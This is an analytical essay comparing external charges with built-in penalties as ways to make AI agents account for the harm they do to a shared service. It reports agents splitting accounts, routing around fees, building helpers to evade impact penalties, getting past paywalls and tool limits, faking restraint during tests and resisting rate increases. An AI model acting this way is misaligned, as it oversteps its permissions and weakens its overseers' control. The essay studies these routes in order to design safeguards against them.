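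A free allowance gives the agent a reason to split its requests across accounts. Suppose each account's first two requests an hour are free, and each extra account costs the agent 1 dollar an hour to maintain. With one account, the agent sends four requests, pays 8 dollars in charges and keeps 24 dollars. With three accounts, it sends two free requests from each, pays 2 dollars to maintain the extra accounts and keeps 34 dollars. Net social value falls from 16 dollars to 10.

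A charge that follows a rising harm curve has the same weakness. Suppose $q$ requests do $q^2/2$ dollars of harm and the operator bills each account for $q^2/2$. Four requests from one account then cost 8 dollars, but one request from each of four accounts costs a total of 2 dollars. A flat rate removes the incentive to split, and so does charging each account for the harm it adds on top of everyone else's requests. Under the second rule, each of the four accounts would owe $(4^2 - 3^2)/2 = 3.50$ dollars, so splitting would raise the total bill from 8 dollars to 14.

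Limits can fail in this way even when no agent is trying to escape them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five customer-service agents with different roles dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own approval limit, and the company capped total compensation at 40 dollars per customer per quarter. The agents could look up earlier payments. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and each of the ten language models tested exceeded it in at least a third of its runs. Agents under stronger performance pressure made larger payments and checked the payment history less often.

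After an AI repair agent changed the workflow's controls, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, which used a single model. That is unlikely to be luck, because even the most careful models had broken the cap a third of the time. The study shows that a limit on each agent won't enforce a limit on the total unless something keeps a running total across all of them. It doesn't show that agents evade charges, since the agents in it faced no charge.

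### A cost to weigh or a reason to refrain

The agent at the partner site breaks no rule. It compares 4 dollars with 1 and takes the cheaper route, as expected of an agent that treats the charge purely as a cost. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another attitude, the "internal point of view", in which people use rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct.

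*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI agents. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their owners and obey the law only when breaking it would probably leave their owners worse off. It also cites the philosopher David Luban, who separates Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs attempts to collect it. On that reading, AI henchmen are closer to the very bad man. A charge works on the bad man, who weighs it against the benefit and pays, but fails on the very bad man, who also weighs it against the consequences of not paying.

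O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey a broad set of laws by design. They accept that people dispute whether an AI system can hold Hart's internal point of view, but argue that designers can make one act as if it did. Nobody has to deploy an agent with bad dispositions, even though some people will inevitably have bad motives.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, sees a further advantage in agents with the internal point of view, which might respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial data and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people might never notice. Kolt thinks sanctions would surely fail in that case, but he also calls building agents that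 see themselves as bound by duty "a tall order", partly because agents tend to game the tests meant to confirm that they see themselves this way.

The partner site is a small example of Schneier's problem. An agent that cared only about obeying the law would still use the site, because the old contract makes it legal. It would stay on the main service and pay the charge only if it also cared about the charge's purpose.

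It also matters whether the agent weighs that concern against the charge. Suppose it dislikes avoiding the charge as much as paying an extra 3.50 dollars a request. Using the partner site is then equivalent to paying 4.50 dollars, so the agent pays a charge of 4 dollars but would switch to the partner site if the charge rose to 5. An agent with a firm policy of paying would not switch at any rate of charge.

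An economist can reply that a correct price works without such motives as long as avoidance costs more than the charge. Holmes's bad man then sends four requests, as a conscientious agent would, and nobody has to investigate which kind of agent it is. The agent can also use the price to decide how many requests to send, whereas a simple duty not to delay anyone would allow none, for a net social value of 0.

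If the operator can forbid the partner route and catches a share $p$ of the requests that use it, a fine $F$ adds $pF$ to the expected cost of avoidance. To make avoidance unattractive, the fine must be at least

$$F = \frac{\tau - a}{p}.$$

With a charge of 4, an avoidance cost of 1 and one request in four caught, this is 12 dollars.

The reply is weaker for capable agents, because much of the cost of avoidance comes from finding a way around the charge, which an agent has to do only once. Suppose discovering the partner route takes $200 of computing. The agent then keeps $30.25 an hour instead of $16, so the search pays for itself in about 14 hours. If a hundred agents share the discovery, it pays for itself in under nine minutes. An operator who relies on the price alone therefore has to keep checking what avoidance costs.

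### Getting round a price and getting round a prohibition

A charge is supposed to make agents look for alternatives. If requests at night did only 1 dollar of harm and waiting until night cost the agent 1 dollar, each request it moved would save 2 dollars overall, so the operator would want the agent to move them. But an agent that meets a prohibition should stop, and even looking for another way in is a failure.

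Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, two of which involved getting round a restriction. In one, Claude reached data that was available only with an access token or for a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The other two kinds were running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which blocks the route instead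 of charging the agent for using it.

The fee cases come closest to routing around a charge. If Claude had found the fee too high and used a cheaper public source, it would have responded to the price as intended. Every price depends on a prohibition against taking without paying, and taking the data without paying breaks it. Anthropic selected these cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it should. But they are a reason not to assume an agent will treat a fee as binding just because a website displays one.

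Asking an agent to break a rule is a poor test of whether it will break one on its own. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models as investment managers, with a limit on how much they could hold of a risky asset. All eight refused every time a user told them to exceed the limit. When they had a target return to meet and no instruction to exceed the limit, two of them exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two more in over 30%.

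The pattern did not hold across all 828 cases in the benchmark, which also covered deception, discrimination and privacy. Six of the eight models broke the rules more often when a user asked them to. But some agents that complied at first began to break rules as their targets rose over 30 rounds. An operator testing for routing should therefore give the agent a demanding goal and a way around the charge, then let it work for a while. None of these studies charged an agent for harm and then offered it an uncharged alternative, so it is not known how often language-model agents would take one.

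### Working out who owes the charge

The agent can also keep using the main service but change who is billed. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in 2030 in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the plan.

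Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification, both of which are difficult in such a case. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human being, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that a sanction falls on the system that made the decision. Sanctioning a different system would give the responsible one no reason to change.

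On the shared service, an agent could start a new copy every hour, send six requests from it and delete it before the bill arrived. Requiring payment in advance prevents this without identifying anyone, because a copy that hasn't paid gets no answer. But this works only when the operator knows the harm at the time of the request and charges everyone the same rate. If the harm appears later, or if the charge includes a free allowance, a rising rate or larger fines for repeat offenders, the operator has to know which requests came from the same agent.

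The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose would supply that information through a digital certificate, carried by every action on the corporation's behalf and traceable to its human owners. The AI managers could give subordinate agents limited permissions, and would have a reason to choose those agents carefully because the corporation would pay for their mistakes. Corporations that chose badly would eventually run out of money.

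Such a corporation would obey the law to protect its assets, like Holmes's bad man. It would therefore have a reason to send the requests through a second corporation with almost no assets, if it could set one up cheaply. Requiring a deposit from each new corporation would raise the cost of doing this.

Delegation between agents also loses information about the original user. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, an agent asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of someone who was entitled to only part of it. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. In a version that passed the person's permissions along with the request, nothing leaked in 20 runs. An operator could similarly require every delegated request to identify the account of whoever started the job, and bill that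 account.

### Activities that move out of a charge's reach

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* supports taxes on AI but describes several ways companies could escape them. A tax on a data centre's electricity or water might lead companies to move computation to wherever the rate is lowest, including abroad. It might also be hard to decide which electricity counts as AI use, since search engines produce results that developers later use as training data. Lawmakers would have to choose whether to tax the developer, the company that deploys the model or the owner of the data centre, and a poor choice could burden the wrong party. A badly drafted tax might even leave a loophole that leads to more harmful activity.

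Charging for something that is harder to move can help. Large data centres in Ohio must pay for at least 85% of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company therefore can't ask for a large connection, leave it idle and shift most of its cost to other customers. The operator of the shared service could similarly charge for places in the queue, whichever website the requests came through.

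The paper also considers some harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy, poorly suited to taxation. A charge allows an activity to continue as long as someone pays, which suits delay on a busy service better than the violation of a right. The paper recommends using taxes alongside other rules, and warns that taxes can be subject to political capture and discourage innovation.

### Helpers that a penalty does not count

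A penalty inside the agent can be safer against some of these routes. If the agent's objective subtracts the harm it predicts, a request through the partner site lowers the objective by 4 for the penalty and 1 for computing, so the agent stays on the main service and sends four requests. But if the penalty counts only requests the agent sends itself, the agent can build a helper to send them. If running the helper costs 1 dollar a request, the result is 5.5 requests and a net social value of 8.25, the same as at the partner site.

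Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review this objection as it applies to general impact penalties. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself can do. If the agent builds a helper, a penalty for losing abilities still works, but a penalty for gaining them can fail because the helper's power doesn't count as the agent's own. To evade the penalty this way, the agent must not control the helper once it starts acting, and building the helper must not itself incur a large penalty. Naiff and Goel report that these conditions do little to prevent the agent from gaining power.

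The stepwise-inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues use in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), adds to the problem. Once a helper is running, it keeps running whether or not the agent acts, so its later effects appear on both sides of the comparison. The penalty can then count those effects only when the agent creates the helper, and only if the comparison extends far enough into the future to include them.

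One reply is to penalise changes in the world, whichever agent causes them. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compare their values with those in a world where nobody had switched the agent on. The effects of any helper the agent used would then count in full. For the shared service, the only feature that matters is how long other users wait. This approach still requires someone to choose the right features and the agent to foresee what its helper will do.

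*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) offers a narrower reply, which concerns whether people can stop a sub-agent that the agent builds. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a sub-agent. It can choose a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it, at the same cost. One version of the agent is indifferent to building the unstoppable kind. An improved version avoids it, but the improvement also gives the agent a weak incentive to lobby. Even a stoppable sub-agent can do harm until someone notices it.

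An external charge can cover the helper without any of this, provided the operator charges for every request, including those from unknown agents. An agent can still avoid the charge by acting where nobody collects it, whereas it can avoid a penalty on its own actions by getting another agent to act.

### Signs of routing

The clearest sign is a fall in billed activity without a matching fall in harm. In the example where some requests are easier to move than others, a charge of 1 dollar cuts billed requests from 6 to 4.5, a fall of 1.5. An independent measurement of other users' waiting time shows the harm falling only from 24 dollars to 22, the equivalent of half a request. So only a third of the fall in billed requests is a real reduction, and the formula for the best rate gives $4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.33$ dollars. The operator can find this rate without knowing where the missing requests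 went, as long as the measurement includes everyone they delay.

Splitting shows up as a cluster of accounts just below a threshold. If 100 accounts send one request an hour and 60 send three, about 80 should send two. If 300 do, many of them are probably stopping at the free allowance of two. The operator can check this by raising the allowance to three for some customers and seeing whether the cluster moves. A cluster doesn't prove splitting, because separate customers may each be economising. Accounts that opened together and request parts of the same data are stronger evidence.

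Growing delegation is harder for the operator to see. The operator can watch for more requests from new or short-lived accounts and for unpaid bills at companies with few assets, but only the agent's owner has the full record of which agent asked which to do what. AI auditors can help review such records. Ma and colleagues gave an AI auditor 100 records, 44 of which contained a planted failure, and it found all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, some of which may have been genuine, so someone would still have to check its findings.

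If the operator compares charged accounts with a random uncharged group to find gaps in the meter, it should put all of an owner's accounts in the same group. Otherwise an agent with accounts in both groups could send its requests through the uncharged ones, which would make the charge look far more effective than it was.

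## Choosing between a charge, a penalty and both

The data-collecting agent makes four requests an hour with either a charge of 4 dollars a request or a penalty of 4 in its objective, so its behaviour is no reason to prefer one over the other. But different people need to know how much harm a request does in each case, and some mistakes are easier to correct in one than in the other.

### Information and adjustment

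To set a charge, the operator has to know how much delay a request causes, which it can find out because it sees everyone's traffic. A designer who sets a penalty may not even know which services the agent will use. The designer can have the agent predict the harm instead, but then the agent needs enough information to make that prediction.

With either a charge or a penalty, only the agent has to know what it gives up by doing less harm. If it sends one request fewer, it gives up $12 - 2q$ dollars' worth of data, and it compares that loss with the charge or penalty of 4 per request. If the operator instead limited every agent to four requests, the limit would be too high for an agent whose data are worth only $8q - q^2$. That agent would send all four, for a net social value of 0. With a charge or penalty of 4, it would send two, for a net social value of 4.

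An operator can usually change a rate faster than designers can change an objective. Suppose the harm rises from 4 to 6 dollars a request, so the best number of requests falls to three. The operator can publish a new rate the same day, but designers who trained a penalty into a model have to retrain it and replace every copy in use. Until they do, each agent sends four requests and net social value is 8 dollars an hour instead of 9, so a month's delay costs about 720 dollars per agent. But designers can edit a planner's penalty immediately, and a rate fixed by contract or statute may take years to change.

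An agent may resist an increase in either the charge or the penalty. At a charge of 4 dollars it keeps 16 dollars an hour. At 6 dollars it would send three requests and keep 9, so preventing the increase is worth 7 dollars an hour to it. The same rise in a penalty takes none of the agent's money, and a planner that judges the future by its present objective would give up only 1 dollar an hour to prevent it. A charge is therefore easier to change than a penalty only if the agent can't influence whoever sets the rate, whether by lobbying or by breaking into the billing system.

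Anyone with access to the log can check that the operator charged 4 dollars for each request. Nobody can find a penalty of 4 by inspecting a trained model, so outsiders have to trust the designer or test the agent. But a charge requires someone to monitor every request. One reason O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) give for building compliance into agents is that regulators may find it too costly to monitor so many opaque systems (*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

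A charge also covers agents that other people built. If ten agents use the service and the designers of three add a penalty, net social value rises by 12 dollars an hour, compared with 40 if all ten take full account of a charge. A charge also raises money that the operator could pass on to the people who waited, which a penalty does not. However, a penalty still applies when the agent moves to a service that has no charge.

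### Correcting the same harm twice

An operator and a designer who don't coordinate may both correct for the delay. The agent then treats each request as costing 8 dollars, so it sends two requests, the point where $12 - 2q = 8$. Net social value is $20 - 8 = 12$, no better than with no correction.

In general, let $w$ be the penalty per request, $\tau$ the charge and $\kappa$ the agent's price sensitivity. The agent stops where $12 - 2q = w + \kappa\tau$. Net social value is highest where $12 - 2q = h$, with $h$ the marginal harm at the best level of traffic. The two agree when

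$$w + \kappa\tau = h.$$

So the charge, as the agent counts it, and the penalty must add up to the marginal harm. As before, an error of $e$ dollars per request costs $e^2/4$. With $\kappa = 1$:

| Penalty | Charge | Requests an hour | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The right charge is $(h - w)/\kappa$, so an operator that doesn't know the penalty can't calculate the charge, even if it knows the harm exactly. Suppose half the agents have a penalty of 4 and half have none. A charge of 4 dollars is right only for the agents with no penalty, and average net social value is 14 per agent, the same as with no charge. The best single charge is the harm minus the average penalty, which is 2 dollars here and gives 15 per agent. The remaining loss of 1 per agent is a quarter of the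 variance of the penalties, so a single charge works well only if the agents have similar penalties.

The operator could temporarily remove the charge from each account to see how much restraint remains, then charge the restrained agents less. But owners would have a reason to make their agents act restrained during the test. An agent that faked a penalty of 4 would pay nothing afterwards and send six requests.

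Designers are better placed to fix the problem because they can see the charge, while the operator can't see the penalty. They can have the agent subtract only the harm it hasn't already paid for, which makes the penalty per request

$$w = \max(0,\; h - \kappa\tau).$$

On the main service, where the agent pays 4 dollars, this penalty is zero. When the agent considers using the exempt partner site, there is no charge, so the penalty returns to 4 dollars. If the agent predicts the harm correctly, this combination avoids double counting and removes the reason to switch sites to avoid the charge. Designers also have to know what each part of a price covers. If 1 dollar of it pays for electricity, the agent should count that dollar in addition to the 4 dollars of delay.

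The owner would notice double counting too. When the agent counts both the charge and the penalty, the owner keeps 12 dollars an hour after paying the charge, compared with 16 when the agent counts only one. The easiest fix is to delete the penalty, but this would also remove the agent's restraint wherever nobody charges it.

### When a price weakens restraint

The adding-up rule assumes that introducing a charge leaves $w$ unchanged, which is sometimes false among people. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under 3 dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine after twelve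 weeks, and the researchers kept counting for four more.

| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and couldn't rule out either. In the first, the parents are entirely selfish. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they feared that being late often might lead to something serious, such as losing their child's place. They took the fine as a sign that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In the second, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and hadn't wanted to take advantage. Once there was a fine, they saw the waiting as a service with a price, and they bought more of it. Both explanations can account for the lateness that continued after the fine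 ended, although the second needs the extra assumption that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up at ten centres, recorded lateness separately for each family. Lateness rose again under the same fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before, so the rise did not come only from the most punctual parents.

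Other fines have worked. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, as Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d’une sanction*. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The threat of exclusion addresses the first explanation for the Haifa result, and the consultation addresses the second. These figures compare one year with the next, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

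*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) describes an experiment in which people were paid in advance for a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Fines paid to the partner made no difference to average performance, because selfish participants did more of the work and participants who cared about others did less. When the fine went to the experimenter, the participants who cared about others did more. Compensating the partner seems to have made breaking the agreement feel like a fair exchange. An operator who passes the charge on to the delayed users might therefore weaken the restraint of agents, or owners, that already cared about those users.

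The effect is far from universal. In online surveys describing similar day-care and tax situations, fines reduced rule-breaking, and people returned to their earlier answers once the fines were removed. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) summarises the theory that rewards weaken people's own motivation when they feel controlling and strengthen it when they feel supportive. Among the examples it cites, payment reduced volunteers' effort in one field study but did not undermine the motivation of programmers on the Apache project.

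A small charge is the riskiest choice for an operator. Suppose training has already led the agent to count 3 of the 4 dollars of harm, so that it sends 4.5 requests and net social value is 15.75. By the adding-up rule, a charge of 1 dollar should raise this to 16. But if the charge removes the agent's restraint, the agent sends 5.5 requests and net social value falls to 13.75. In that case, any charge below 3 dollars is worse than none. If the operator then removes the charge and the restraint doesn't return, the agent sends six requests. An operator who expects this effect should charge the full 4 dollars or nothing.

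### Do prices weaken restraint in language models?

The closest evidence comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which tested twelve models as purchasing assistants that had to follow environmental rules. Stating the penalty for a violation could lead a model to calculate that breaking a rule was worthwhile instead of treating it as a legal duty. Models with heavy safety training mostly followed the rules, while models built for completing tasks were more likely to treat them as one cost among others and break them when penalties were low.

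This resembles the Haifa result, and the selfish explanation fits it well, because a model can learn from a stated penalty how minor the consequence of a violation is. But no one has tested whether the effect persists in language models after the penalty is removed, as it did in Haifa. A model without memory starts afresh when someone deletes the penalty from its prompt, so a permanent loss of restraint would have to come through memory or further training. It is also not known whether charging an agent for harm weakens any concern for others it learned in training.

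Other experiments suggest that models don't respond to costs from human-like motives. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players repeatedly chose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The option to punish each other raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32. The drop came from the cost of the punishment and not from the word used for it, which is evidence against explaining it by what a fine means to the agent.

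In *Reading the Room* (2026), models joined a simulated community and had to work out which of its habits were real norms. When they were charged for copying habits, nearly all of them became much worse at both following the norm and doing their own task, although the charge should have made them drop the pointless habits. The charge was for imitation, not harm, but an operator who saw the same pattern could easily mistake an agent's confusion for weakened restraint.

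How an incentive reaches the model also matters. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that telling models about an incentive had no effect in any of the four tasks where this was tested, whereas penalties built into the payoffs changed behaviour. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary models cooperated too much in economic games and responded only weakly to incentives. They therefore trained models on the best strategies for an explicit utility function. If such training carried over to real work, designers would know roughly what $w$ and $\kappa$ were, and could tell the operator.

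### External sanctions and guilt

People are subject to both kinds of correction. *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell, 2001) compares legal sanctions with the moral incentives of guilt, disapproval, virtue and praise. It considers each system's cost to society, the size and likelihood of its sanctions, and the information it needs.

People can feel guilty without being caught, because they know what they have done, but they can be fined only if someone finds out. However, guilt is only so strong, and some people feel very little of it. Parents and schools also take years to teach a moral rule, so moral rules have to be simple and change slowly, while a legislature can write detailed rules and amend them. Morality alone is therefore the better choice when people gain little from misbehaving and the harm is small. Law is worth adding when both the gain and the harm are large.

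A penalty on predicted harm resembles guilt in that it applies whether or not anyone is watching. Unlike with guilt, designers can train it into one model and copy that model, which changes the cost. Suppose metering costs 1 dollar an hour for each agent, and training in a working penalty costs 100,000 dollars once. The penalty becomes cheaper after 100 hours with a thousand copies in use, or after 10,000 hours with ten. If the operator keeps a log anyway, metering costs almost nothing extra. Copying also repeats any flaw in the penalty in every model, so it lacks the safeguard of human consciences, which fail in different ways.

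### Laws or shared values

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that good laws will matter more than shared values in dealing with advanced AI. A partly sympathetic reply is that compliance with rules is easier to check than values. An outsider can find out whether a company gives its staff their breaks, but can hardly tell whether all its decisions about breaks serve the right values. The same is true of an AI system, and almost everyone affected by it would have to trust the values that somebody else put in. The exception in this reply is a system that quickly became more powerful than the rest of society, since nobody could enforce a law against it. A charge likewise works only while someone can collect it.

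In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that threats alone won't restrain a capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Such a system already expects people to switch it off, so a further sanction adds no deterrence. In their model, both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best to attack first although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Small trades would then make peace more valuable to both sides than attack, and a system with property and future income would have something to lose.

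The proposal matters for charges because an agent that expects to lose everything will not respond to them. It depends on people still having something the system wants, which Salib and Goldstein expect to remain true for longer than many others do. Letting an agent own property also carries a risk, since the agent could use its money to get around fines as well as to pay them. Designers would need these rights less if they could reliably build in concern for others, so the disagreement is largely about whether they can.

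*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares an agent's reward function to a contract. No contract lists everything that might happen, so courts and shared norms fill the gaps. A worker told to carry boxes knows not to knock over a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. On this view, designers should build agents that can work out what the community would expect in cases the reward doesn't cover. Neither a charge nor a fixed penalty would then be enough on its own. The comparison also suggests that long price lists carry a risk, which the parents in Haifa illustrate, because an agent that sees a price on some harms may conclude that the others are free.

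### A test for each condition

The table gives a test for each condition and the design most likely to work if the condition fails.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure | Design that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent counts the cost | Remove the charge, then double it | The number of requests doesn't change | A penalty, if the agent already shows restraint; otherwise a limit on access |
| The rate equals marginal harm | Measure the harm of one more request | The rate and the harm differ | A charge, if harm changes often; a penalty on total harm, if the agent can predict it |
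| The meter covers the harm | Measure harm in random hours without the log | Harm per dollar billed varies widely | A penalty on predicted harm, with a weaker charge |
| The meter is secure | Try to falsify it, and compare bills with outside measurements | Measured harm exceeds billed harm | A penalty on predicted harm |
| The agent can't route around the charge | Charge a random half of owners and compare all their activity | Bills fall faster than harm | A penalty that includes helpers, or a charge on every request from any source |
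| The charge and penalty add up to the harm | Compare the value of the last request with its harm | The agent gives up requests worth more than their harm | Either one alone, or a penalty on unpaid harm |
| The charge leaves restraint intact | Compare uncharged behaviour before and after a trial charge | The agent does more harm after the trial than before | A penalty alone, or a charge for the full harm |

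A penalty on predicted harm appears often in the last column because it doesn't use the operator's meter, but the owner still has to test it before relying on it.

A charge works well for a company that rents out time on shared computers to agents with many different owners. The main harm to other customers is delay, which the company can measure from its own records. Agents can't edit those records if the company keeps billing on separate machines. The company can collect payment before each job, so an agent with no assets can't run up a bill, and it can change the rate as traffic changes. If some agents resell their time, the company can charge for each place in the queue, whoever uses it. It could also remove the charge for a random sample of owners to measure how much restraint their agents already have, then lower the general rate by the average. But a meter for computing time doesn't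 record what a job does. If a customer's agent uses the machines to attack someone else's website, the company should prohibit it and not treat the rental fee as payment for the harm.

An agent that handles a company's email, files and payments is a much harder case. It might send a confidential document to the wrong person or cancel an order that a customer depends on. Nobody could list every such harm in advance, so any measure used to set the charge would miss some of them. A high charge on something easy to count, such as emails, could lead the agent to send chat messages instead. The main safeguard here should be a penalty or broad training against harm, together with limits on what the agent can access and human approval for irreversible actions.

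A charge can still help if it falls on the owner after the harm has happened, since a court can award damages for a harm that nobody listed beforehand. This need not count the harm twice. If the owner pays the damages and none of the charge reaches the agent, the agent's $\kappa$ is zero and its penalty should equal the full harm. The damages give the owner a reason to install that penalty. But if victims notice and trace only one harm in four, ordinary damages cost the owner 1 dollar for every 4 dollars of harm, and in the base example the owner would want an agent that counts 1 dollar and sends 5.5 requests. Insurance can weaken the incentive further. O'Keefe and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, a similar field, insurers have apparently done little to improve security practices. Courts would have to multiply the damages by four to make up for the harms that go untraced, or the law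 would have to require the restraint directly, as proposals for law-following AI do, and someone would then have to test the agent for it.
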